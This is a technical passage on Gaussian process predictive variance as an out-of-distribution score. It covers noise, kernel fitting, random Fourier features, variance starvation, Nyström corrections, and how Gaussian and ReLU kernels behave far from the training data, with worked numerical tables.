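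‖φ(x) − Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ)‖² + σ²|a|² = k(x, x) − 2aᵀk(x) + aᵀ(K + σ²I)a

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the earlier expression with K + σ²I in place of K, so the same steps give a = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x) and the minimum

v_σ(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

The error of this best prediction is uncorrelated with the observations and therefore, for Gaussian variables, independent of them. So v_σ(x) is the posterior variance of F(x) given the noisy data. The inverse exists whenever σ² > 0, even if training inputs repeat.

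The same coefficients also make sense for a fixed function and for non-Gaussian noise. Kanagawa and colleagues showed in 2018 that these coefficients minimise the sum of the squared worst-case error over functions of norm 1 and the variance that the noise adds. This result requires only that the noise terms are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance σ². The resulting prediction is the same as in kernel ridge regression, a standard method that fits the outputs by least squares and penalises the squared norm of the fitted function. The strength of that penalty is the noise variance.

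The minimum is no longer a pure squared distance, because it includes the penalty σ²|a|². We can recover a distance by extending each input's embedding with a component of length σ along its own new direction, perpendicular to everything else. The squared distance from a new input's extended embedding to the span of the extended training embeddings is v_σ(x) + σ². This is the variance of a new noisy measurement at x, while v_σ(x) alone is the variance of the function value there. More data doesn't reduce the σ² term, because the noise is independent across measurements. The term is the same for every new input, so it doesn't affect how a detector ranks them.

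The table compares the two kernels with and without noise.

| Test input | Gaussian kernel, σ² = 0 | Gaussian kernel, σ² = 0.1 | 1 + xx′, σ² = 0 | 1 + xx′, σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a training input) | 0 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.404 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.627 | 0.662 | 0 | 0.239 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 3.78 |

Noise has little effect on the variance for the Gaussian kernel but a large effect for the linear one. Two noisy points don't determine a line exactly, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance. At 10, exact interpolation would weight the two outputs by −4 and 5, which multiplies the noise variance by 16 + 25 = 41 and gives 4.1. The penalty shrinks these coefficients to −3.45 and 4.79. The predictive variance is then 3.78, the sum of the squared distance to the span (0.29) and the penalty (3.49). At 1, exact interpolation averages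 the two outputs, which halves the noise variance.

The two observations reduce the linear kernel's variance at 10 from 101 to 3.78, a drop of 96%. They leave the Gaussian kernel's variance there practically unchanged at 1.000. The linear kernel's variance is still larger, even though the data removed far more of it, so whether a large value marks an unfamiliar input depends on the kernel.

Users often add a small σ², called jitter, even when the observations are exact, because K may be so close to singular that rounding errors ruin the inverse. Even a tiny jitter can change a detector's AUROC, which depends only on ranks. With the linear kernel and σ² = 10⁻⁶, the variance is about 0.0000005 at 1 and 0.00004 at 10. Both are negligible, but a detector that ranks inputs by variance places 10 above 1, whereas the exact noise-free variance ranks them equally. The ranking here comes entirely from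 the size of the coefficients.

### What holds for any fixed kernel

Three facts follow from the formulas when both the kernel and σ² are fixed in advance.

The variance does not depend on the labels, because the prediction error is independent of the observed outputs. Shuffling all the labels in a training set would not change the variance at any test input.

Adding training data never raises the variance. A new training input cannot shrink the span, so the distance to the span cannot grow. With noise, we can give the new observation a coefficient of zero and keep the old error, so the minimum cannot rise. If the new input is z and v(z) is positive, the noise-free variance at x falls by exactly c(x, z)²/v(z), where c(x, z) is the posterior covariance of F(x) and F(z) before the addition. With the Gaussian kernel and a single training input at 0, the noise-free variance at 1 is 0.632. Adding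 a training input at 2 reduces it by 0.280, to 0.352. Repeating an input has no effect without noise, since its embedding is already in the span, but it reduces the variance when measurements are noisy because averaging them cancels some of the error. With σ² = 0.1 and measurements only at 0, the variance there is 0.091 after one measurement and 0.048 after two.

How quickly the variance falls as training inputs are added depends on the smoothness of the kernel and the number of input coordinates, d. For a Matérn kernel, a stationary kernel with an adjustable smoothness α, Kanagawa and colleagues show that the noise-free variance at x is at most a constant times h^(2α) once h, the radius of the largest hole in the training data near x, is small enough. On an evenly spaced grid of n inputs, h is proportional to n^(−1/d), so the bound is proportional to n^(−2α/d). If α = 3/2, doubling the number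 of training inputs divides the bound by eight with one coordinate but reduces it by only about 2% with 100. Images are not spread over a grid, so this rate doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows why even ordinary test inputs can keep a high variance when d is large.

The variance declines faster with a smoother kernel, and exponentially with the Gaussian kernel. Kanagawa and colleagues caution against choosing the smoothest kernel just to get a faster rate. A smoother kernel allows fewer functions, so the true function is more likely to be too rough for it, and the kernel matrix K is more likely to be nearly singular.

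The noise-free variance is zero wherever φ(x) lies in the span of the training embeddings, so it is zero at every training input. For the Gaussian kernel it is zero nowhere else, because the embeddings of distinct inputs are linearly independent. For the kernel 1 + xx′, any two distinct training inputs make the variance zero everywhere.

### How labels return when the kernel is fitted

In practice, most users choose the kernel's parameters using the observed outputs, as Kanagawa and colleagues advise, so the outputs indirectly affect the variance.

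A common method is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed outputs under the Gaussian process. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate kernel on held-out data, is an alternative. Without noise, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

−½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π

where y is the column of outputs and det K is the determinant of K. The first term penalises a kernel under which the outputs are surprising. The second penalises a kernel that spreads its probability over many different outputs.

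Suppose we have to choose between the Gaussian kernel used so far and a wider one, exp(−(x − x′)²/50), whose functions vary over distances five times as long. If the outputs at 0 and 2 are both 1, the marginal likelihood is about 3.7 times higher for the wide kernel. If they are 1 and −1, it is more than 50,000 times higher for the narrow kernel, since the wide one makes such a sharp change very unlikely. The choice has large consequences for the variance:

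| Test input | Narrow kernel | Wide kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.627 | 0.0065 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.823 |

Changing one label can thus change the variance at 3 by a factor of nearly 100, although the inputs are the same.

When the kernel is fitted to the data, adding data can also raise the variance. If the outputs at both inputs are 1 and we choose the wide kernel, the variance at 3 is 0.0065. Adding a third observation, −1 at input 4, makes the narrow kernel far more likely. Switching to it raises the variance at 3 to 0.348, even though 3 now has a training input on either side. The new observation shows that the function is rougher than it seemed and that the earlier variance was too low.

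Multiplying the kernel by a constant s² multiplies every noise-free variance by s², so it doesn't change the ranking of test inputs or the detection AUROC. The marginal likelihood is highest at s² = yᵀK⁻¹y/n, which adjusts the variance to the scale of the labels. For the narrow kernel, this value of s² is 1.16 when the labels are 1 and −1, and 116 when they are 10 and −10. The width of the kernel, or the depth and weight variances of a random network, can change the ranking.

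### The cost of the exact variance

The standard way to compute the variance is to factorise K, or K + σ²I, into a triangular matrix times its transpose. This takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations for n training inputs, so doubling the training set multiplies the number of operations by eight. Each test input then requires n kernel values and roughly n² further operations. The posterior mean takes only about n operations per test input once K⁻¹y is known.

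For the 45,000 training images that Lee and colleagues used, the factorisation takes about 3 × 10¹³ operations, which is manageable on modern hardware. Storing K at the usual eight bytes per number takes about 16 gigabytes. With a million images, storage rises to 8 terabytes and the factorisation to more than 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Fitting the kernel adds to this, because K must be computed and factorised again for every candidate setting. For large training sets, researchers therefore replace K with a low-rank approximation or replace the embeddings with short random ones. *Make the Most of What You Have* (Epperly, 2025) constructs the low-rank approximation from a small fraction of K's entries.

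## Approximating the kernel with random Fourier features

If each embedding were a list of only M numbers, we could compute the variance with an M-by-M matrix instead of K, however large the training set. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) shows how to draw such lists at random for any continuous stationary kernel, meaning one that depends only on the difference x − x′.

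### Cosines with random frequencies

The method relies on Bochner's theorem: a continuous function k(x − x′) is a kernel if and only if it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. If k(0) = 1, this measure is a probability distribution, the spectral distribution of the kernel. For a real-valued kernel this means

k(x − x′) = E_ω[cos(ω·(x − x′))]

where ω is a random vector of frequencies from the spectral distribution. Smooth kernels have mostly low frequencies, and rough kernels also have many high ones.

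The squared-exponential kernel has a Gaussian spectral distribution. Many papers write this kernel as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ is now the inverse of the squared bandwidth. If a Gaussian variable u has mean zero and variance s², the average of cos(ut) is exp(−s²t²/2). Setting s²/2 equal to γ shows that each component of ω has variance 2γ. This agrees with Rahimi and Recht, who give 2dγ as the average squared length of ω for inputs with d coordinates.

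*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) applies these features to the hidden layer of a trained network. It gives √(2γ), the standard deviation of the random frequencies, where the variance usually goes. Using that value as the variance would produce the kernel exp(−√(γ/2)‖x − x′‖²), which is twice as wide as intended when γ = 8.

To turn the theorem into an embedding, draw ω from the spectral distribution and a phase b uniformly from [0, 2π), and give the input x the number √2 cos(ω·x + b). The product of the numbers for two inputs is

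2 cos(ω·x + b) cos(ω·x′ + b) = cos(ω·(x − x′)) + cos(ω·(x + x′) + 2b)

As b runs from 0 to 2π, the angle 2b goes around the circle twice, so the second cosine averages to zero. The first averages to k(x − x′). One such product is a very noisy estimate of the kernel, so we average M of them. This gives the random Fourier features

φ_j(x) = √(2/M) cos(ω_j·x + b_j), for j = 1, …, M

From here on, φ(x) stands for this list of M numbers, and k̂(x, x′) for the inner product of two such lists.

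### A cosine network with frozen weights

The features are the hidden units of a network with one hidden layer and a cosine activation, whose input weights ω_j and biases b_j are random and fixed. If the output weights are independent with mean zero and variance 1, the product of the network's outputs on x and x′ has mean k(x − x′) over all the weights and biases, at any width, by Williams's calculation, and mean k̂(x, x′) over the output weights alone.

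The phase is important for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If every b_j is zero, the second cosine no longer averages out and the kernel becomes k(x − x′) + k(x + x′). Since cosine is an even function, x and −x then have the same embedding, and every such network returns the same output for both. A training input at x would therefore remove all the noise-free variance at −x, even if −x were far from every training input. A uniform phase removes the extra term, while Gaussian biases with standard deviation s multiply it by exp(−2s²), which is 0.14 for s = 1 and 0.0003 for s = 2.

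Rahimi and Recht also describe a version without phases, in which each frequency contributes both a cosine and a sine. The product for one frequency is then cos(ω·x)cos(ω·x′) + sin(ω·x)sin(ω·x′), which equals cos(ω·(x − x′)) with no extra term.

Bochner's theorem covers only stationary kernels, and the ReLU kernel isn't stationary. But the variance computation below also works with random ReLU units divided by √M as features.

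### The error in a kernel value

Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, derived the variance of k̂ exactly. Writing δ for x − x′, it is

[1 + ½k(2δ) − k(δ)²]/M with phases, and [1 + k(2δ) − 2k(δ)²]/M with cosine–sine pairs

where M counts all features, so M/2 frequencies supply the pairs. For distant inputs the kernel values vanish and both standard deviations are 1/√M. The table gives them for M = 1,000 and the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2).

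| Distance between inputs | Exact kernel value | Standard deviation, phases | Standard deviation, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.032 | 0.032 |

For the squared-exponential kernel, sine-cosine pairs are at least as accurate as cosines with random phases at every distance between inputs. Sutherland and Schneider nevertheless found random phases in all three of the machine-learning libraries they checked. Random phases also don't guarantee that k̂(x, x) = 1. *Learning with Density Matrices and Random Features* (González, Gallego and colleagues, 2021) corrects this by dividing each φ(x) by its length.

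The last row matters most for the variance. An input far from all the data should have an embedding perpendicular to every training embedding, but the features give it a small random similarity to each one.

Other results limit the largest error over all pairs of inputs in a region of diameter ℓ. Rahimi and Recht proved the first such bound, and Sutherland and Schneider tightened it to

Pr(largest error ≥ ε) ≤ 66 (Rℓ/ε)² exp(−Mε²/(8(d + 2)))

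where R² is the average squared length of ω. This form holds for pairs when ε ≤ Rℓ. For phases, 66 becomes 98 and 8(d + 2) becomes 32(d + 1). Suppose the inputs have ten coordinates, the region has diameter 10 and the kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). To keep every error below 0.1 with 95% probability, the bound asks for about 180,000 features in pairs or 670,000 with phases. A standard deviation of 0.1 for a single distant pair takes only 100. The bound says nothing about the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖₁), because the frequencies of that kernel have infinite variance. *Scalable Machine Learning Algorithms using Path Signatures* (2025) points to later bounds that depend exponentially less on the size of the region.

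### Computing the variance from features

Let Φ be the table with one row of features for each of the n training inputs, so that ΦΦᵀ approximates K. Substituting k̂ for k in the formula for v_σ(x) gives

v̂(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x) − φ(x)ᵀΦᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹Φφ(x)

This still contains an n-by-n matrix. But Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ equals (ΦᵀΦ + σ²I)⁻¹Φᵀ, which we can check by multiplying out, and the expression then simplifies to

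v̂(x) = σ²φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + σ²I)⁻¹φ(x)

*Federated Bayesian Optimization via Thompson Sampling* (2020) proves that the two forms agree, so the only approximation is in the kernel. Radji and Maillard (2026) omit a factor of ΦᵀΦ from the formula in the background section of *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, but prove the correct formula in the appendix.

The algorithm has five steps:

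1. Draw the frequencies and phases once, and use the same ones for all training and test inputs.
2. Start with the M-by-M matrix A = σ²I.
3. For each batch of training inputs, compute the table of features Φ_B, add Φ_BᵀΦ_B to A and discard the batch.
4. Factorise A into LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular.
5. For a test input x, solve Lu = φ(x) and return σ²|u|².

Step 3 takes about nM² operations in total, step 4 takes M³/3 and step 5 takes about M² per test input. With n = 50,000 and M = 1,000, building A takes 5 × 10¹⁰ operations, factorising it takes 3 × 10⁸, and storing it takes 8 megabytes. The exact method takes 4 × 10¹³ operations and 20 gigabytes. When more data arrive, we resume at step 3 without revisiting the old inputs. If the new batch has B inputs and B is much smaller than M, updating A⁻¹ directly takes fewer operations, roughly BM².

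Radji and Maillard use this computation in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Their bonus is ½ log(1 + v̂(x)/σ²), which ranks states exactly as v̂ does. They use 1,024 features. Each round of experience contains 32 × 128 = 4,096 states, and they add only 256 of these (6.25%) to A, mainly to stop the bonus from shrinking to zero too quickly. After four rounds, A contains as many states as there are features. The bonus should shrink for states similar to those already visited, but with so few features it also shrinks for states unlike any of them.

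### Variance starvation

Random features have the same weakness as kernels estimated from sampled networks. The feature vectors of M training inputs can span the whole M-dimensional feature space. The noise-free distance is then zero for every input, however unusual, even if the exact kernel makes it zero only at the training inputs.

This is a form of overfitting. With n coefficients to match the M features of a test input, a perfect fit is usually possible once n reaches M. Overfitting also biases v̂ downward at any M. For coefficients chosen in advance, the error measured with random features is correct on average. But the algorithm picks the coefficients that minimise the error for the features drawn, so the average of v̂(x) over random draws never exceeds the exact variance.

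A positive noise term prevents the variance from reaching zero, but it can still be far too small. Let λ₁, …, λ_M be the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, and define the effective dimension

d_eff = λ₁/(λ₁ + σ²) + … + λ_M/(λ_M + σ²)

A direction adds nearly 1 to this sum if the training data determine it well relative to the noise, and nearly 0 otherwise. Features with different frequencies are uncorrelated over test inputs scattered across a region much wider than the kernel, and each has an average square of 1/M. The average of v̂(x) over these inputs is therefore 1 − d_eff/M, while the exact variance far from the data is 1. Over the training inputs, v̂ averages σ²d_eff/n.

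The table applies these two formulas to n = 50,000 training inputs, M = 1,000 features and σ² = 0.1. The input coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). The effective dimensions are estimates based on the known eigenvalues of this kernel and a standard approximation for large random matrices.

| Input coordinates | Effective dimension | Average v̂ far from the data (exact value: 1) | Average v̂ at the training inputs |
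|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.99 | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 980 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 998 | 0.0024 | 0.0020 |

With one coordinate, the data determine only about 14 directions, and an out-of-distribution input keeps nearly all its variance. With five coordinates, the variance at that input is about 40 times too small. With ten, it is about 400 times too small and only a fifth higher than the variance at the training inputs.

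Variance starvation distorts the scale of the variance before it distorts the ranking of inputs. With five coordinates, the average variance at distant inputs is still twelve times that at training inputs, so a detector could have a high AUROC even though its variances are badly wrong. As σ² approaches zero, v̂(x) approaches zero for every input, but v̂(x)/σ² approaches φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x), which still differs between inputs. A threshold set on the scale of the exact variance would miss almost all the distant inputs.

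This problem is called variance starvation. In an example with 2,000 features from *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues, 2020), predictions away from the data are visibly worse with 1,000 observations than with four, so the problem can begin before n reaches M. They attribute this to Fourier features being efficient only for stationary processes. A Gaussian process with a stationary kernel stops being stationary after conditioning, because its variance becomes low near the data and stays high elsewhere.

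Accurate predictions don't rule out variance starvation. Rahimi and Recht tested their features on five datasets, each with far more training inputs than features. On a census dataset with 18,000 training examples, 500 frequencies gave an error of 5%, compared with 9% for an exact kernel method. The training inputs' feature vectors could still have spanned the whole feature space, which would make the noise-free predictive variance zero for every possible input.

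### Error bounds for the variance itself

Most theory concerns kernel values. *Low-Dimensional Embeddings for Gaussian Kernels on Manifolds* (2026), for example, bounds the errors in kernel values and in the distances between pairs of embeddings. The predictive variance, however, depends on all the training inputs, so small errors in individual kernel values can add up.

Radji and Maillard do bound the error in the variance. If no kernel value is off by more than ε and the exact values are at most 1, they show that

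|v̂(x) − v_σ(x)| ≤ ε(1 + 1/λ₀² + 2/λ₀ + ε/λ₀), where λ₀ = σ²/n

They assume that λ₀ stays constant, so the noise term σ² grows in proportion to the number of training inputs. If σ² is instead fixed at 0.1, then λ₀ is 0.000002 for 50,000 inputs. For ε = 0.03, the bound is then about 7 billion, for a quantity that lies between 0 and about 1. With λ₀ = 1, the bound falls to a useful 0.12, but σ² is then 50,000, and even 50,000 measurements at one input would only halve the variance there. The assumption doesn't hold in their own experiments, which fix σ² at 1.

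The bound in *Bidirectional Information Flow (BIF)* (2025), a paper on Gaussian processes with learned kernels, has the same problem. An error of Δ in each kernel value can produce an error of up to nΔ in the kernel matrix. For Δ = 0.03 and n = 50,000 inputs, this is 1,500, compared with a noise term of 0.1. Both bounds describe the worst case, so the variance may still be accurate, but they don't guarantee it when the training set is large and the noise is fixed.

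*Integrated Variational Fourier Features for Fast Spatial Modelling with Gaussian Processes* (2023) gives a more favourable result for features with regularly spaced frequencies. The errors in the predictive mean and variance vanish as the number of features grows. But a regular grid is practical only for inputs with a few coordinates, such as positions on a map.

### More features or better frequencies

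The simplest remedy is to make M much larger than the effective dimension. In the example with five coordinates, the average variance far from the data rises from 0.02 to about 0.62 with 10,000 features, and reaches 0.9 with about 43,000. Building A with that many features takes 9 × 10¹³ operations, more than twice as many as the exact factorisation. Adding features therefore helps mainly when the data have a low effective dimension, as with a smooth kernel and few coordinates.

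We can also choose the frequencies more carefully. Orthogonal random features make the frequency vectors perpendicular to one another in blocks, which spreads them more evenly and reduces the error in kernel values. In *Random Fourier features for kernel ridge regression*, Avron, Kapralov and colleagues (2017) instead draw frequencies from a modified distribution with statistical guarantees for kernel ridge regression. *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016) gives a simple regression example in which 100 features fitted by a variational method can reproduce the exact Gaussian process, while 100 random features cannot. Better frequencies make each feature more useful, but M features still span at most M dimensions. If the variance comes from the features alone, it will therefore become too small given enough data.

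### Nyström approximation with the residual

The Nyström method builds features from the data instead of random frequencies. It selects m training inputs as landmarks and projects every exact embedding onto the span of the landmarks' embeddings. If K_m is the kernel matrix of the landmarks and k_m(x) the column of their kernel values with x, the features are

φ̃(x) = K_m^(−1/2) k_m(x)

The squared length of φ̃(x) equals the squared length of the projection. The rest, k(x, x) − |φ̃(x)|², is the squared distance from the exact embedding to the landmarks' span. *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (2019) keeps this residual to prevent starvation:

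ṽ(x) = k(x, x) − |φ̃(x)|² + σ²φ̃(x)ᵀ(Φ̃ᵀΦ̃ + σ²I)⁻¹φ̃(x)

Here Φ̃ is the matrix of Nyström features for the training inputs. When m = M, computing ṽ takes about as many operations as the random-feature method. The Nyström method works with any kernel, including the ReLU kernel.

The residual is essential for detection. With 0 as the only landmark in the earlier example (kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), training inputs 0 and 2, σ² = 0.1), φ̃ is practically zero at the distant input 10, so the residual is 1 and ṽ is correctly 1. Without the residual, the variance would be 0 at 10 and 0.089 at the landmark, so the detector would wrongly rank the landmark as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

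The remaining weakness is false alarms. In the same example, ṽ is 0.98 at the training input 2, where the exact variance is 0.091, because 2 is too far from the only landmark. A detector would therefore treat 2 almost like the input 10. To avoid this, the landmarks must cover the training data well. Epperly studies randomly pivoted Cholesky, an algorithm that picks each new landmark with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the span of the landmarks chosen so far. This gives rare kinds of training input a good chance of being picked, whereas uniform sampling would often miss them.

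Sketching, which compresses the kernel matrix with random projections, is another way to reduce the computation. Liu, Honorio and Cheng, in *Statistically and Computationally Efficient Variance Estimator for Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove an error bound for a sketched variance. This variance measures how much the prediction at x would vary if the noise in the training labels were redrawn. It is the term σ²|a|² from the noisy case, whereas the posterior variance also includes the squared distance. For a squared-exponential kernel, the coefficients a shrink to zero far from the data, and so does this variance. As an out-of-distribution score, it would rank the most distant inputs as the most familiar. Liu and colleagues leave the extension to Gaussian processes for future work.

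### Random features with an exact correction

Wilson and colleagues noticed that random features represent the Gaussian process well before conditioning and fail only when they also have to represent the effect of the data. They therefore use features for the first task and the exact kernel for the second. The method relies on Matheron's rule, which turns a random function f from the unconditioned process into one from the posterior:

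f_post(x) = f(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − f(X) − ξ)

Here f(X) is the column of values of f at the training inputs, y is the column of observed outputs and ξ is simulated measurement noise. The correction shifts f according to the gap between the real and simulated observations. To draw f, we give each random feature an independent Gaussian weight with variance 1 and sum the weighted features. We repeat the procedure to get many posterior functions, and their variance at x estimates the predictive variance.

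This avoids starvation because the coefficients (K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x) come from the exact kernel and do not depend on the features drawn. The resulting variance, averaged over random features, equals the exact v_σ(x). For a squared-exponential kernel, the correction vanishes far from the data, leaving the full variance of f.

The method still requires factorising K, which takes a lot of computation for a large training set, but it reduces the computation at test time. With n = 50,000, M = 1,000 and 100 sampled functions, each test input takes about 5 million operations, compared with 2.5 billion for the exact variance. A variance estimated from 100 samples has a typical relative error of 14%, which could change the ranking of inputs with similar variances. To avoid the factorisation, Wilson and colleagues replace the training inputs in the correction with a small set of representative locations.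 The result then depends on how well these locations cover the data, as with Nyström landmarks. For a detector that needs only the variance, the Nyström formula is simpler and has no sampling noise at test time.

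## How the variance behaves away from the training data

Exact computation removes the approximation error, but the kernel still determines whether the variance detects out-of-distribution inputs. The Gaussian and ReLU kernels give very different variances at inputs unlike the training inputs.

### The Gaussian kernel as a density estimate

With the coefficients a = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x), the predictive variance is

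v_σ(x) = k(x, x) − [a₁k(x₁, x) + … + aₙk(xₙ, x)]

For the Gaussian kernel, the first term is 1 at every input. D'Angelo and Henning compare the bracket to a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training input and adds up the bumps. The sum is large where training inputs are crowded and nearly zero far from all of them. On this reading, the variance is roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which makes it a suitable out-of-distribution (OOD) score if OOD means improbable.

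The comparison is nearly exact when the training inputs lie far apart relative to the width of the kernel. K is then close to the identity matrix, so aᵢ is about k(xᵢ, x)/(1 + σ²) and

v_σ(x) ≈ 1 − [k(x₁, x)² + … + k(xₙ, x)²]/(1 + σ²)

The square of a Gaussian bump is a narrower Gaussian bump, so the bracket is an ordinary density estimate up to a constant factor.

When the bumps overlap, the coefficients depend on the whole training set. Duplicating every training input doubles the sum of the bumps but leaves the noise-free variance unchanged. The coefficients can also be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. For example, with training inputs at 0 and 2, the coefficient of φ(0) for the test input 3 was −0.072.

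*Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions* (Pauwels, Bach and Vert, 2018) derives a more precise relation to the density. For a density p and a penalty λ, let C_λ(z) be the minimum, over all functions f with f(z) = 1, of the average of f(x)² under p plus λ‖f‖². If p is high around z, f must be large where many inputs fall, so C_λ(z) is large. If we average over the n training inputs instead of p and set λ = σ²/n, the predictive variance at z is exactly λ/C_λ(z).

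Their main theorem gives the limit of C_λ(z) as λ shrinks. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness α and inputs with d coordinates, it implies that wherever p(z) is positive

v_σ(z) ≈ constant × (σ²/(n p(z)))^(2α/(2α + d))

So the variance follows a power of the density instead of a constant minus the density. Inputs in less dense regions still get higher variance, but the differences shrink as d grows. With α = 3/2, a tenfold drop in density multiplies the variance by 5.6 when d = 1, by 1.8 when d = 9 and by 1.07 when d = 99. For real training sets, the formula can serve as a guide but isn't guaranteed to hold, because Pauwels and colleagues' finite-sample error bound is too loose when σ² stays fixed as n grows.

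For the same kernels, their results also imply that the variance stays above a positive constant outside the support of p and falls to zero inside it.

### Dense data and the Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian kernel lacks this last guarantee. *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels* (De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo, 2012) shows that the distance to the span of the embeddings of all inputs in a region can recover that region only if, for every point outside it, the kernel allows a function that is zero throughout the region but not at that point. The functions of the Gaussian kernel are analytic, so one that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. Noise-free observations that fill an interval therefore reduce the variance to zero at every input, however distant. The exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/γ), allows rougher functions and can recover any closed region.

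The effect appears with few training inputs. The table gives the noise-free variance at input 3 when the training inputs are evenly spaced from 0 to 2.

| Number of training inputs | Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2) | Exponential kernel, exp(−\|x − x′\|) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.627 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.865 |
| 9 | 0.008 | 0.865 |

With the exponential kernel in one dimension, only the nearest training input on each side affects the variance, so adding inputs inside the interval does not change the variance at 3. With the Gaussian kernel, nine exact values closely constrain a smooth function well beyond the last of them. This extrapolation needs large coefficients of alternating sign, which greatly amplify any noise. With σ² = 0.1 and the same nine inputs, the variance at 3 therefore stays above 0.3. The Gaussian kernel is usable as a detector partly because of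 the noise term.

### Length scale and dimension

The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale. D'Angelo and Henning note that the density estimate becomes exact only with infinitely many data points and a length scale that shrinks to zero. With a limited training set, ℓ can be too small or too large. If the training inputs are 0 and 2 and ℓ = 0.1, the variance at 0.5 equals the variance at 10 to ten decimal places, so the variance can't be used to distinguish a gap between training inputs from a point far outside them. With ℓ = 5, the variance at 3 is only 0.0065, even though 3 lies outside the range of the training inputs.

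A length scale between these extremes usually exists when inputs have one or two coordinates, but it may not when they have many. Independent random inputs with many coordinates tend to have nearly equal lengths and to be nearly perpendicular. Suppose that 100 training inputs all have length 10 and are exactly perpendicular to one another. One test input is ordinary, so it also has length 10 and is perpendicular to every training input. The other is blank, with every coordinate equal to zero.

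With ℓ = 1, both variances are close to 1. With ℓ = 10, the noise-free variance is 0.64 for the ordinary input and 0.02 for the blank one. The blank input is closer to every training input than the training inputs are to each other, so a detector would accept it and flag the ordinary one. D'Angelo and Henning expect the density analogy to hold less well on images for a similar reason: ordinary distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity.

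### The ReLU kernel without biases

Unlike the Gaussian kernel, the ReLU kernel has a prior variance that depends on the input. For one hidden layer without biases, scaled as in the earlier derivation, the prior variance k(x, x) is |x|²/2, so it grows with the input's norm and is zero for an all-zero input.

A ReLU unit without a bias also satisfies max(0, u·(cx)) = c max(0, u·x) for any c > 0. The outputs of a network of such units scale the same way at any depth, so φ(cx) = cφ(x). If x is a training image, the embedding of a brightened copy cx is in the span of the training embeddings, and its noise-free variance is zero. For any other x, the noise-free variance of cx is c² times that of x.

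The table works this out for a single training input of length 1.

| Test input | Prior variance | Variance, σ² = 0 | Variance, σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training input | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0098 |
| A copy ten times as long | 50 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Length 1, at 90 degrees | 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.450 |
| Length 10, at 90 degrees | 50 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Length 0.1, at 90 degrees | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| Blank input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

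Without noise, the tenfold copy has the same predictive variance as the training input itself. With a little noise, its variance rises from below that of the unit input at 90 degrees to above it (0.98 against 0.450), because the coefficient needed to reproduce the copy also multiplies the noise. A variance of 0.98 is still small compared with the copy's prior variance of 50.

Short inputs cause the opposite problem. With σ² = 0.01, the input of length 0.1 points in a direction absent from the training set, but its variance is less than half that of the training input. A detector with this kernel would classify almost any sufficiently dark image as in-distribution.

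Dividing the variance by the prior variance, as described earlier, removes the effect of length. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) proposes a related score based on how much the training data reduce the variance. In the table with σ² = 0.01, the training input removes 98% of the prior variance for itself and for its tenfold copy, and 10% for every nonblank input at 90 degrees. The dark input now correctly looks unfamiliar, but the score does not depend on brightness at all and is undefined for the blank input.

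Centring the data, a routine step before training, can make distant inputs even harder to detect. If the centred training inputs surround the origin, every distant input is a scaled copy of some input close to the data. The data then explain nearly as large a share of the variance at the distant input as at the closer one.

### What biases change

Biases in the hidden layer break the exact scaling. A unit with a bias computes u·x + b, which is what a unit without a bias computes when we append a constant 1 to x. If b has variance 1, like each coordinate of u, and the output has no bias, the kernel is the same ReLU kernel applied to the extended input (x, 1). Since (cx, 1) is not a multiple of (x, 1), its embedding is no longer in the span.

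With the same noiseless unit training input, adding biases raises the variance of the tenfold copy from 0 to 17.6, out of a prior variance of 50.5. The input of length 10 at 90 degrees has a variance of 44.2. The blank input now has a variance of 0.215, out of a prior variance of 0.5, so biases fix this case too.

However, they don't make the influence of the training input fade with distance. When the test input is the training input scaled by c, the constant coordinate becomes negligible as c grows, and both the predictive variance and the prior variance grow in proportion to c². Their ratio approaches 0.43, so one training input still removes 57% of the prior variance arbitrarily far away in its own direction. With the Gaussian kernel, a training input removes almost none of the prior variance a few length scales away.

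### Two clusters of training inputs

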